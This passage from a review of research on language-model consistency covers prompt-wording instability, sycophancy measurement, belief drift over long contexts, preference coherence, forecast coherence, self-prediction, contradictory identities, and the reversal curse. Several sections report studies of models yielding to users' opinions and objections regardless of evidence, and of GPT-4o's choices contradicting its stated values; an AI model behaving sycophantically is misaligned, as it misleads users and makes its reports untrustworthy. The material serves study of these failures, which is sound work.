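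Chen concluded that models fail as "ordinary readers" because their design is random and arbitrary. Randomness is the easier problem, because a judge could ask the same question 500 times and see how the answers divide. Repetition does not remove the influence of an irrelevant remark, which pushes the answers in one direction, and it does not help if the company has replaced the model behind a familiar product name. Lawrence Lessig, who moderated the panel, wondered whether some of the instability comes from how companies deploy models, in which case a model built for courts might avoid it.

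The comparison with people is also incomplete. Chen argued that a person would probably say the same thing about the tomato in six months, but an experiment on models cannot show that.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) varied the form of the question in *Prompting from the bench*. They asked 15 models, in nine ways, whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 short stories about insurance claims. Some versions asked whether the claimant was covered or not covered, some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement about coverage, and some offered two lettered options. All nine answers gave the same judgement in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and story. GPT-4 was the most stable model, but all nine of its answers agreed on just 5 of the 138 stories, and eight of the nine agreed on another 63.

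A model that says "yes" to every yes-or-no question and always picks the same letter does well on the paraphrase test but badly on this one, because it will judge the claimant covered in five versions and not covered in four. Llama 1B, after training to follow instructions, split five to four on 129 of the 138 stories. Its answers may therefore show only a preference for certain words rather than an unstable view of what the policy means.

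Some of the nine versions are confusing for people too, such as the one that asks whether the model disagrees that the claimant is not covered. But even without the four versions whose answers most often differed from all the others, the answers all agreed in only a third of cases. A lawyer could exploit this by rewording the question until the model gives the desired answer. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little or no post-training because the argument for consulting models rests on how much text they were trained on. Their rates are therefore weak evidence about current reasoning models.

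Chen still sees a use for models, because agreement among many models under many different prompts may indicate that a word has a clear ordinary meaning. This is a better test than asking one model once, although models trained on much the same text could all make the same mistake.

### When the user has an opinion

A user's opinion about the answer can influence a model more than a remark about colours. Pres and colleagues describe sycophancy as a failure of invariance, meaning that the model's answer changes with the user's opinion. As *THESIS-MoE* (2026) points out, a model that agrees with the user is not being sycophantic if it would have given the same answer anyway. Some developers now train models to ignore such cues, as Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja did in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025).

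*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a broader definition of sycophancy that includes unearned praise and silence about a user's mistake, but not politeness or warmth alone. Such praise and silence are harder to test for because there may be no single right answer. *SyPS* (2026) avoids this problem by describing the same situation in eight ways. In some versions the user sounds confident, in others hesitant, upset or eager for approval. If the model affirms some of these users more than others, the difference must come from the social cues.

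For factual questions, most studies count how often a model changes its answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that this count mixes up how strongly the user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a model gives option C a probability of 0.8 and option B 0.1, a lead of 8 to 1. The user says "I think the answer is B", and the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.4, a lead of 1.25 to 1. The model still answers C, so a simple count records no change, but the claim has cut the lead by a factor of 6.4. If the lead had started at 2 to 1, the same effect would have changed the answer.

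Yao and colleagues call the logarithm of the lead the gap, and the amount by which a claim reduces it the push:

push = log(lead before the claim) − log(lead after the claim)

The model switches to the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. The researchers measured both in 13 versions of small open models, taken from different stages of training, and found two separate behaviours. If the user's claim came before the question, even models that had only been pretrained moved toward it, and they moved further for a professor than for an unreliable source. If the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative after the model had answered, the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version gave up its answer more often than the pretrained model it came from.

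How often a model gives in to a user's objection depends heavily on how the objection is worded. The SycEval test found more sycophancy when the user objected before the model answered than when the user objected afterwards. But in the milder versions of the test, only the early objection named an alternative answer. Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 49 percentage points across five experiments. When both objections named an answer, three of the five experiments showed more sycophancy when the user objected after the model had answered, the reverse of the original finding.

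Moving the instruction about answer format from the objection to the original question also changed how often models gave in. On the same 36 questions, one small model gave in 19 percentage points more often and another 8 points less often. A sycophancy rate therefore depends on the script used in the test as well as on the model.

### After a long conversation

Context can change a model's answers even when nobody objects to them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on an issue, gave them a task, and then asked again. Some models debated another model, or were given its arguments to persuade them, for up to ten rounds on moral dilemmas and on whether to answer risky requests. Others read long political texts or did research online, then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

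| Model | Changed after debate (%) | After persuasion with facts (%) | After reading (%) | After research (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

Debate and persuasion appeared to have a much larger effect than reading, but the topics were different. The risky requests were also ones that one model had accepted and another had refused, so models could easily go either way on them. Some answers might have changed if the researchers had just asked again. Chance cannot explain the whole effect of reading, though, because the models tended to move toward the politics of what they had read.

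Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position. After debate, GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 40.0 percent, although Claude's stated views had changed much less often. When one model tried to persuade another, stated views mostly shifted in the early rounds, while the choice of tools kept changing as the conversation went on. Asking a model for its opinion at the end of a long session may therefore not reveal how much its behaviour has changed.

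### When a change is no fault

Changing an answer is sometimes reasonable. Two logically equivalent wordings can convey different information. For example, a speaker who describes an outcome as a loss rather than a missed gain may be hinting at what they think of it. A user's opinion can also be evidence, especially if the user is an expert.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. Suppose a speaker is eight times as likely to say "B" when B is right as when C is right. Hearing this speaker say "B" should multiply the odds of B against C by eight, a push of log 8, which would exactly cancel the 8-to-1 lead in the earlier example. If the speaker picked an option at random, the push should be zero. It was therefore sensible for the pretrained models in Yao and colleagues' study to trust a professor more than an unreliable source.

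The same rule implies that an objection that overturns a weakly held answer will often be too weak to overturn a firmly held one. But when a user objected and named an alternative, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as weakly held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance with the user rather than a response to evidence.

Llama 3.1 8B was one of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested. When it had answered wrongly and the user replied with the right answer, it accepted the correction more than 95 percent of the time. A model that accepts whatever answer the user names would do just as well, so checking whether the new answer is right is not enough to show a willingness to learn.

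It is harder to tell whether a model has learned something from a long text. Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey topic, but the models' views still shifted, and the shifts were not consistently smaller. The models were apparently responding more to the text's general outlook than to its arguments on the topic. But the researchers chose the sentences by similarity of meaning, which can miss passages that give good reasons for a policy without mentioning it.

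The results for persuasion are also ambiguous. Facts changed GPT-5's stated position more often than any other technique, as one would hope, but endorsements by high-status people changed it almost as often, at 64.4 percent. For GPT-OSS-120B, both rates were 24.4 percent. In *The Epistemic Cost of Preference Optimization*, Atri proposes varying the pressure on a model and its access to evidence separately. If an answer changes when the user becomes more insistent but the evidence stays the same, the model has no new information to justify the change.

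## Consistency of preferences, forecasts and self-descriptions

Researchers can test a model's consistency even on questions that have no answer to look up. Nobody can mark a preference for a kayak over a horse as right or wrong, or score a forecast about 2028 before 2028, but researchers can check whether a model's preferences fit together and whether its forecasts obey the rules of probability. They can also compare what a model says about itself with what it does.

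### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of short descriptions from a set of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked them to choose one by answering only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the two options, because some models tend to pick a particular letter regardless of the option it labels. Pooling the answers gives a probability for each pair, such as a 70 percent chance of choosing the kayak.

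Swapping the order of the options matters most when a model has no strong preference. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders, so its pooled preference was 50–50. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models express indifference by always answering "A". A bias toward the letter A that appears only when the model has no strong preference would produce the same answers, and it would still be a failure of invariance. Under either explanation, pooling the two orders is reasonable, and it made the models' other choices easier to predict.

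The next step is to give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the model tends to choose whichever outcome has the higher one. Because choices vary from run to run, Mazeika and colleagues treat the utility of an outcome x as a random quantity that follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

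where Φ(z) is the chance that a value from a standard bell curve falls below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84 percent. A program adjusts the means and variances until the formula matches the recorded choices as closely as possible. The researchers then check how well the utilities predict choices that the program has not seen.

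These predictions became more accurate as models became more capable. Preference loops also became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen trios of outcomes formed a loop. Random choices would produce a loop in a quarter of trios, so the low rate is strong evidence that the models' choices follow some order. The utilities predicted free-form answers less well. When asked which painting they would save from a museum fire, for example, even the largest models named the option with their highest utility only a little more than 60 percent of the time. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

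The utilities fitted to a model's choices can also conflict with its description of its own values. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between outcomes involving different numbers of lives in different countries, fitted a utility curve for each country, and used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. The same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. The choices and the denial cannot both reflect its values, and neither shows what the model would do in a real decision.

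### The value-ladder experiment

A utility function that fits one set of choices may not predict choices about new outcomes. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this by making small changes to the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved A to B.

They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one outcome ordered from worst to best, with the original outcome fourth. A ladder about receiving a generator, for example, might run from a poor one to an excellent one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and human reviewers marked 35 for revision. GPT-5.5 then screened 146 candidates. Each ladder had to pass three tests, one of which required GPT-5.5 to put the seven shuffled versions back in exactly the intended order.

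Each model then compared every rung with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder. It made each comparison 20 times, ten in each order, for about 420,000 choices in total. For each ladder and statement, this gives seven win rates, one per rung. A win rate is the share of trials in which the model chose the rung over the statement, and it should never fall as the outcome improves. Ajayi and colleagues call this strict monotonicity, although it allows ties.

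The first curve below passes and the second fails.

| Rung | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First curve, wins out of 20 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| First curve, win rate | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Second curve, wins out of 20 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| Second curve, win rate | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

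The second curve fails only because the model chose the fifth rung one time fewer than the fourth. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produces 3,000 curves, and its score is the percentage that pass. If the seven win rates were all different and in random order, one curve in 5,040 would pass.

| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
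| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Scores did not rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full-size GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, scored 60.0 percent. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, and the smallest scored higher with reasoning than the largest did without it. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make small models more coherent, but they did not test this.

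When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they rarely got the order wrong. GPT-5.4 with reasoning chose the better rung 99.4 percent of the time. Its choices were inconsistent only when it compared the same rungs with something else.

### How both studies can be right

A curve can fail without containing a preference loop. Suppose the fourth rung beats a statement in 95 percent of trials and the fifth rung beats it in 90 percent. The curve fails, but there is no loop because the model still prefers both rungs to the statement. If the win rate instead fell from 80 to 30 percent, there would be a loop, because the model would prefer the fourth rung to the statement, the statement to the fifth rung and, in a direct comparison, the fifth rung to the fourth. The ladder score counts both failures equally.

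The studies also compare different kinds of outcomes. Three outcomes drawn at random from the 500 might be a kayak, an interest-rate rise and an asteroid impact, which are easy to rank. Neighbouring rungs, by contrast, differ only slightly, so a small inconsistency can reverse their win rates. The fitted utility function treats such reversals as noise.

Small errors also add up, because a single drop in any of a curve's six steps makes the whole curve fail. A model that avoided a drop on 91 percent of steps would pass only about 57 percent of curves if the steps were independent, which is close to the score of GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Across all curves, 77 percent had a statistically reliable upward trend, but only 60 percent passed, so many of the failed curves probably rose overall despite some dips.

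Some of the dips may be chance. If a model's true probabilities were exactly the win rates in the first curve above, and each rung got 20 independent trials, fewer than half of the measured curves would pass. The real trials probably varied less, because Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, but one stray answer can still make a curve fail. They define two checks for separating real reversals from noise but include no results for either in their tables. They report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, so near-ties cannot explain every failure.

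The ladders themselves may cause other failures. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to check 146 candidates for steps that changed something besides the intended property. Nine passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. They kept the inconclusive ones. The models' near-perfect accuracy in direct comparisons limits how much such changes can matter, but a change that doesn't affect the comparison between two rungs could still affect a comparison with an outside statement.

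For these reasons, strict monotonicity may overstate incoherence. It can also overstate coherence, because a flat curve passes. A model that always answered "A" would have a win rate of 0.50 on every rung and score 100 percent. Flat curves can be sensible, since any generator is better than an asteroid impact, but they are little evidence of whether a model responds to improvements. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, also had flat average curves. With reasoning on, only 58 percent of its curves tested as trending upward, compared with 86 percent for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, which had one of the lowest scores. The ranking of models is therefore less certain than the finding that none of them passes every time.

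The findings about size disagree partly because the studies covered different ranges. Mazeika and colleagues compared models from half a billion to more than 400 billion parameters, and a trend across that range may not hold among three recent models from one company. Still, Llama 3.1 8B matched GPT-5.4 on the ladders, which should not have happened if coherence simply grew with capability.

Results also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89 percent of curves about life and species but only 39 percent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements about freedom in their training text. This is plausible, but the 89 percent figure comes from only four ladders and the 39 percent figure from three.

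### Forecasts as betting odds

A forecaster who gives the Democratic and Republican candidates each a 60 percent chance of winning the same election is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the other side a profit, which economists call arbitrage. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test forecasts before the outcome is known.

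The test has ten checks, each based on a rule of probability. One requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to sum to 1. Another requires that P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B). If a party has a 50 percent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 40 percent chance of passing a law, the chance that it wins and passes the law must be 20 percent. A program generates the related questions, and the model answers each one separately.

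Measuring a violation by how far the probabilities are from adding up to 1 treats some very different errors as equal. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 for an event and its negation are off by 0.10, and so are 0.01 and 0.89. But in the second case, the missing 0.10 could turn a 1 percent risk into an 11 percent one. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market that uses the model's probabilities as prices. A trader who moves a price from f to p gains ln(p/f) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm and a negative gain is a loss.

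If an event is priced at 0.50 and its negation at 0.60, the trader does best by moving the prices to about 0.4495 and 0.5505.

| Outcome | Gain on the event | Gain on the negation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | ln(0.4495/0.50) = −0.106 | ln(0.4495/0.40) = 0.117 | about 0.010 |
| It does not happen | ln(0.5505/0.50) = 0.096 | ln(0.5505/0.60) = −0.086 | about 0.010 |

The guaranteed gain, here 0.010, measures the inconsistency. For probabilities of 0.01 for an event and 0.89 for its negation, the gain is about 0.057. Paleka and colleagues counted any gain of at least 0.01 as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs.

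Consistency can also be a sign of accuracy. Forecasters usually measure accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. On questions from prediction markets, violations of the conditional-probability check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score across the forecasters tested, so the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. But on questions written from news articles, violations of the negation check had a correlation of −0.36, so the less consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. A forecaster who always says 50 percent also passes the negation check, which is one reason not to rely on any single check.

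In the newer test by Andrews and Sarkar, which uses stock returns, models differed much more in coherence than in accuracy. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while all 15 models had Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Randomness explained little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer to 95 percent of questions in all five runs.

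Context had a much larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added short personal notes to the prompt, and most of them, including a remark about having had coffee that morning, made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent. The two most harmful notes were an expression of optimism and a layperson's guess of "around 70%". The largest increases in incoherence were about tenfold. A user's optimism might be weak evidence about a stock, but it should shift all the related probabilities coherently.

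Models do better when the related events belong to a single question. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on checks such as whether they rate Bitcoin at least as likely to finish the year above $200,000 as above $220,000. If a model gives such probabilities side by side, it can easily put them in order. This would fit Andrews and Sarkar's finding that incoherence almost vanished when all the questions were in one prompt.

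### Making forecasts consistent without making them worse

Adjusting contradictory forecasts to make them consistent doesn't show which one was wrong. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least one point and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least five. Winning by at least five points entails winning by at least one, so it cannot be more likely. Setting both probabilities to 45 percent is the smallest correction, but if one of the original forecasts was accurate, this makes it less accurate.

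Paleka and colleagues tried this kind of correction with GPT-4o mini, replacing its forecasts with the prices an arbitrageur would set. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but they did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks. Training a model to forecast has mixed effects too. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a small model's arbitrage violations fell by 15 percent overall after such training, but its violations of the negation rule rose by 46 percent.

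In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success by using the reasons behind each forecast. For every question, they generated related ones, such as its negation or the same question with a higher or lower threshold. A GPT-5.1 system searched the news and answered each question separately, recording its reasoning. They then trained a smaller Qwen model to read all the answers and reasoning together and revise the probabilities. The training rewarded accuracy and consistency, and penalised large departures from the original forecasts.

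The table compares this method with three alternatives on questions that were new to the Qwen model. Negative numbers are improvements over the original forecasts. The last two columns measure violations of the rules that the probabilities of exhaustive, mutually exclusive outcomes sum to 1 and that an event is never more likely than one it entails.

| Method | Brier score (%) | Sum violations (%) | Entailment violations (%) |
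|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3 | −86.1 | −82.5 |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6 | −41.5 | −53.5 |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8 | −100 | −100 |
| Language model without this training | +4.0 | −100 | −100 |

Perfect consistency was therefore easy to achieve, and in one case it came with worse forecasts. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reasoning from their trained model's input, its accuracy improved by only 2.7 percent instead of 9.3, about as much as with the purely arithmetical correction. Most of the benefit evidently came from working out which forecast was better supported. Someone still has to specify how the questions relate, and the method takes a lot of computation for large groups of questions.

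### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model's description of itself can conflict with its behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro an arithmetic problem whose answer is 623, and both got it right. When they added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini did so in all ten. But when asked whether the statement would change its answer, each model said no.

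The full test has nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour, including how likely it is to answer correctly and which part of a prompt affects its answer most. For each one, the researchers run the model several times to see what it does, then ask it in a separate query to predict its behaviour.

Raw accuracy is misleading here because a model whose answers change in only 5 percent of cases can score 95 percent by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure skill, which is the model's accuracy minus that of a baseline that uses only the overall rate at which its answers change. A model that scored 96 percent in this example would have a skill of 0.01.

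Current models have some skill at predicting their own behavior, but they are far from perfect, and the strongest models are not always the best at it. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 was asked how often its code for a problem would call any of a list of built-in functions. It estimated 92 percent, expecting to use the function that finds a maximum. It used a listed function in only one of five attempts and wrote out the comparison by hand in the others. Its explanation had mentioned that alternative but treated it as rare. Five attempts give only a rough estimate of the true rate, but a true rate of 92 percent would be very unlikely to produce this result.

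Training can improve these predictions. Zeng and colleagues made practice questions from about 100 datasets, ran each model to find the right answers, and rewarded it for predicting them. Training on a mixture of question types raised the overall skill of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Training on one type often helped with others, though unevenly. Harder practice based on long conversations helped two of the models but made Qwen3-8B worse.

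A model may get better at predicting its own behaviour without being able to observe its own workings, by relying on the prompt and general knowledge of how language models behave, much as an outsider would. If it could observe its own workings, one would expect it to predict itself better than another model could. The evidence for such an advantage is mixed. One comparison between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B found it, but the trained Qwen model sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than the trained Llama model did. The source of a prediction hardly matters for consistency, since any correct prediction agrees with the behaviour.

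### Contradictory identities

Developers can also tell a model what to identify with, such as its weights, a single conversation or a stable character. In *The Artificial Self* (2026), Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues put one such identity in the system prompt, showed the model several alternatives, and asked it to rate how much it would like to switch to each. One alternative was the weights identity with contradictions added, which models consistently rated far below the others.

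Douglas and colleagues suggest that this follows from how models learn, because predicting text involves modelling whoever is producing it, and a coherent speaker is easier to model than an incoherent one. But they tested only one contradictory identity, and the coherent version appeared in the same prompt, which may have made the contradictions unusually easy to spot.

A follow-up experiment removed both of these features. It used contradictory versions of six identities and never showed a model both the coherent and the contradictory version of the same identity. The experiment ran 4,200 trials across five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Every coherent identity still got a higher average rating than its contradictory version, so the original finding did not depend on a direct comparison.

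The results changed when the model's own system prompt gave it the contradictory identity. In 36 of 48 combinations of identity and alternatives, models with a contradictory identity gave it the highest average rating, and in the other 12 they rated it second. Contradictory identities can therefore be stable, in the sense that models with one often prefer to keep it.

Much of this stability came from GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which rated their assigned identity highest in every combination. GPT-4o rarely mentioned contradictions. Grok 4.3 often criticised them in the alternatives but called its own identity consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its own identity and often rated it lower, but sometimes explained them away as productive tensions or as insertions it could ignore.

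A model may rate its current identity highly only because developers train it to follow its system prompt. The follow-up reported no margins of error, and some of its contradictions may have been milder than the original ones. Both experiments rely on what models say they prefer, and Zeng and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about such reports. Neither experiment tested whether a model with a contradictory identity behaves less consistently on other tasks.

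## Why language models contradict themselves

Researchers have found several mechanisms that would produce contradictions, either by training small models on artificial text or by examining the internal workings of larger ones. It is much less clear how much each mechanism contributes to the contradictions of commercial chatbots, which nobody has traced to a single cause.

### Consistent authors, inconsistent majority

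Language models learn from text written by millions of people who disagree with each other, so a model could easily repeat their conflicting claims. A model could also contradict itself even if it learned only from authors who never contradict themselves.

Suppose three authors write about Marie Curie. The first gives the usual dates for her death and the start of the Second World War, 1934 and 1939. The second mistakenly thinks she died in 1944. The third knows when she died but, like some historians, dates the start of the war to Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931.

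| | Curie died in 1934 | The war began in 1939 | Curie died before the war began |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second author | No | Yes | No |
| Third author | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each author is consistent, but the majority accepts the first two statements and rejects the third, even though the first two entail it. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. It can arise only with three or more statements that conflict as a group, because a majority of consistent authors cannot accept both a statement and its negation.

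Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, suggest that pretraining can lead language models to contradict themselves in the same way a majority can. Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its training text. If the three authors wrote equally often, the model would affirm each of the first two statements with probability 2/3 and the third with probability 1/3. A system that always picked the likelier answer would give the majority's contradictory answers every time. One that sampled each answer separately would give them about 30 percent of the time (8/27).

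The probabilities themselves are coherent. Someone who thought each author equally likely to be right about everything would hold exactly these probabilities, and no bookie could offer that person a set of bets that guaranteed a loss (a Dutch book). The contradiction appears only when separate yes-or-no answers replace the probabilities.

Contradiction should also be rarer within a single conversation. Each of these authors is consistent, so a model that has just written that Curie died in 1944 should continue as the second author would. This may be partly why GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became almost coherent when Andrews and Sarkar put all their questions in one prompt, although the model could also have compared the numbers directly.

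### Models trained on simulated authors

Betz and Richardson tested their idea on artificial text so that they knew what every author believed. The language had 200 names and two relations, which one can read as "is taller than" and "is shorter than" among 200 tennis players. Each simulated author ranked some or all of the players by height, so its beliefs never contradicted each other, and wrote short texts that drew conclusions from the ranking. For example, if player 2 is taller than player 1 and player 1 is taller than player 9, then player 2 is taller than player 9.

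The researchers created 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors, generated 101,000 texts for each, and trained a new model on each collection. They measured a model's belief in a sentence by hiding the relation and recording the probability the model gave to "taller".

When more than two-thirds of the authors had a view they could express on a sentence, the model's probability for that sentence typically differed from the share of authors who agreed with it by about 10 to 15 percentage points. When a third or fewer had such a view, it typically differed by about 23 to 40 points. The models' probabilities therefore roughly matched the balance of opinion on subjects that most authors wrote about.

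Some models violated transitivity in as many as one in five of the sets of sentences tested. Models tended to be more inconsistent when the combined views of the authors they were trained on were more inconsistent, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson attribute the models' inconsistency to how the models combine these views, for lack of another explanation. But that correlation accounts for only about 29 percent of the variation between models, so other causes, such as imperfect learning, could explain much of the rest.

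Their test is also stricter than the rules of probability. It takes three sentences that cannot all be true and counts a violation if the two lowest probabilities add up to more than 1. Probability theory requires only that all three add up to no more than 2. In the Curie example, the two accepted statements and the negation of the third each have a probability of 2/3. These probabilities fail the test even though they are coherent, so some of the violations may reflect reasonable uncertainty.

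The proposed remedy was to train each model on its own writing. The model continued sentences it already gave a high probability. A program kept the continuations the model rated most likely, hid the relations in them, and trained the model to fill in the hidden relations. The program repeated these steps 600 times. The procedure did not check for contradictions or identify which sentences were true.

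Violations nevertheless fell sharply. For societies of 15 authors who disagreed a lot and compared only players close together in their rankings, the rate fell from about 15 percent to less than 4 percent. Further training on the authors' original texts had no comparable effect.

Betz and Richardson think this worked because the models had learned to draw conclusions as well as repeat facts. A model's text sometimes reached a conclusion to which the model otherwise gave a low probability, and training on that text raised the probability. They compare the process to reflective equilibrium, a philosophical method of adjusting beliefs until they fit together.

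A model could also pass the test by assigning every statement a probability of 0.5. Most models' probabilities did move toward 0.5 at first, but they then moved back toward 0 or 1 without the contradictions returning.

The experiment had no true ranking of the players, so it cannot show whether the remedy makes a model more accurate or just settles it on one of many consistent rankings. It does show that a model trained on texts by consistent authors can still contradict itself. Betz and Richardson leave open whether this explains contradictions in models trained on ordinary language, and whether those models could correct themselves in the same way.

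### Facts learned in only one direction

A model could have inconsistent knowledge even if all its training text were true and consistent, because it can learn a fact in a form that it cannot use to answer a related question. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". They included 30 paraphrases of each fact, all with the name and description in the same order, and then asked about each fact in both directions.

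| Order in the training text | Right when the question keeps the order (%) | Right when the question reverses it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

Berglund and colleagues trained a model on sentences that put a name before a description. When prompted with the description, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the same dataset, a failure they called the reversal curse. The model could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so it was capable of the inference.

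The way models learn explains the failure. When a sentence gives Hawthorne's name before the title, training on it raises p(title | name), the probability that the title follows the name. The reversed question depends on p(name | title), which nothing in the sentence raises. Bayes' rule relates the two probabilities, but no step in training enforces that relation.

The researchers also found signs of the curse in GPT-4, now an old model. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even with ten attempts per question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as Pfeiffer's son. Training to protect privacy might have made GPT-4 less likely to answer, but older Llama models without post-training showed the same pattern.

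Strictly speaking, this is a failure of coherence more than of consistency, unless the model denies that Cruise is Pfeiffer's son.

Reversing a fact also requires inverting the relation, since "every labrador is a dog" does not entail "every dog is a labrador". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore writes a fact as ARB and its reversal as BR⁻¹A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse of R, as "child of" is the inverse of "parent of". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models fail at reversal because of the order of the words in training, and rejected the explanation that they do not understand such pairs of relations. Training on both orders made models almost equally accurate in the two directions.

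Language models still show the reversal curse. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports four tests in which the training text gave many facts in both directions, so that a model could learn that the relations were reversible, but gave others in one direction only. After standard training to predict the next token, models correctly reversed the one-direction facts close to 0 percent of the time.

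Two other training methods did better. The first hides words and has the model fill them in using the text on both sides. The second keeps next-token prediction but puts a copy of each sentence, with some words blanked out, before the full sentence. The model therefore reads "____ is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" before it has to predict the director's name. The table shows the share of reversed questions answered correctly in three of the tests.

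| Test | Filling in hidden words (%) | Blanked copy, then full sentence (%) | Either method, but never hiding the name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The two methods used different pretrained models in the last two tests, so the table does not show which method is better. The last column shows that a model learned to produce the name from the description only if training had sometimes made it do so.

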